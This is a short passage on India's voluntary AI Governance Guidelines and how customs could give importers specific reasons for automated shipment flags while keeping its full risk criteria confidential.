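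India's AI Governance Guidelines, which the electronics and IT ministry published in November 2025, are voluntary. They recommend accountability, fairness, understandable AI systems and ways to complain about harm, but they set no specific rules for automated customs flags, so an importer couldn't rely on them to get a shipment released.

Customs has good reason to keep some details secret, since a dishonest trader could use a full list of risk factors to avoid detection. But it could still tell an importer that a heat number appears on another company's certificate, or that a factory's licence doesn't cover the declared grade. An honest importer could then correct a typing error the same day instead of waiting for a laboratory result.
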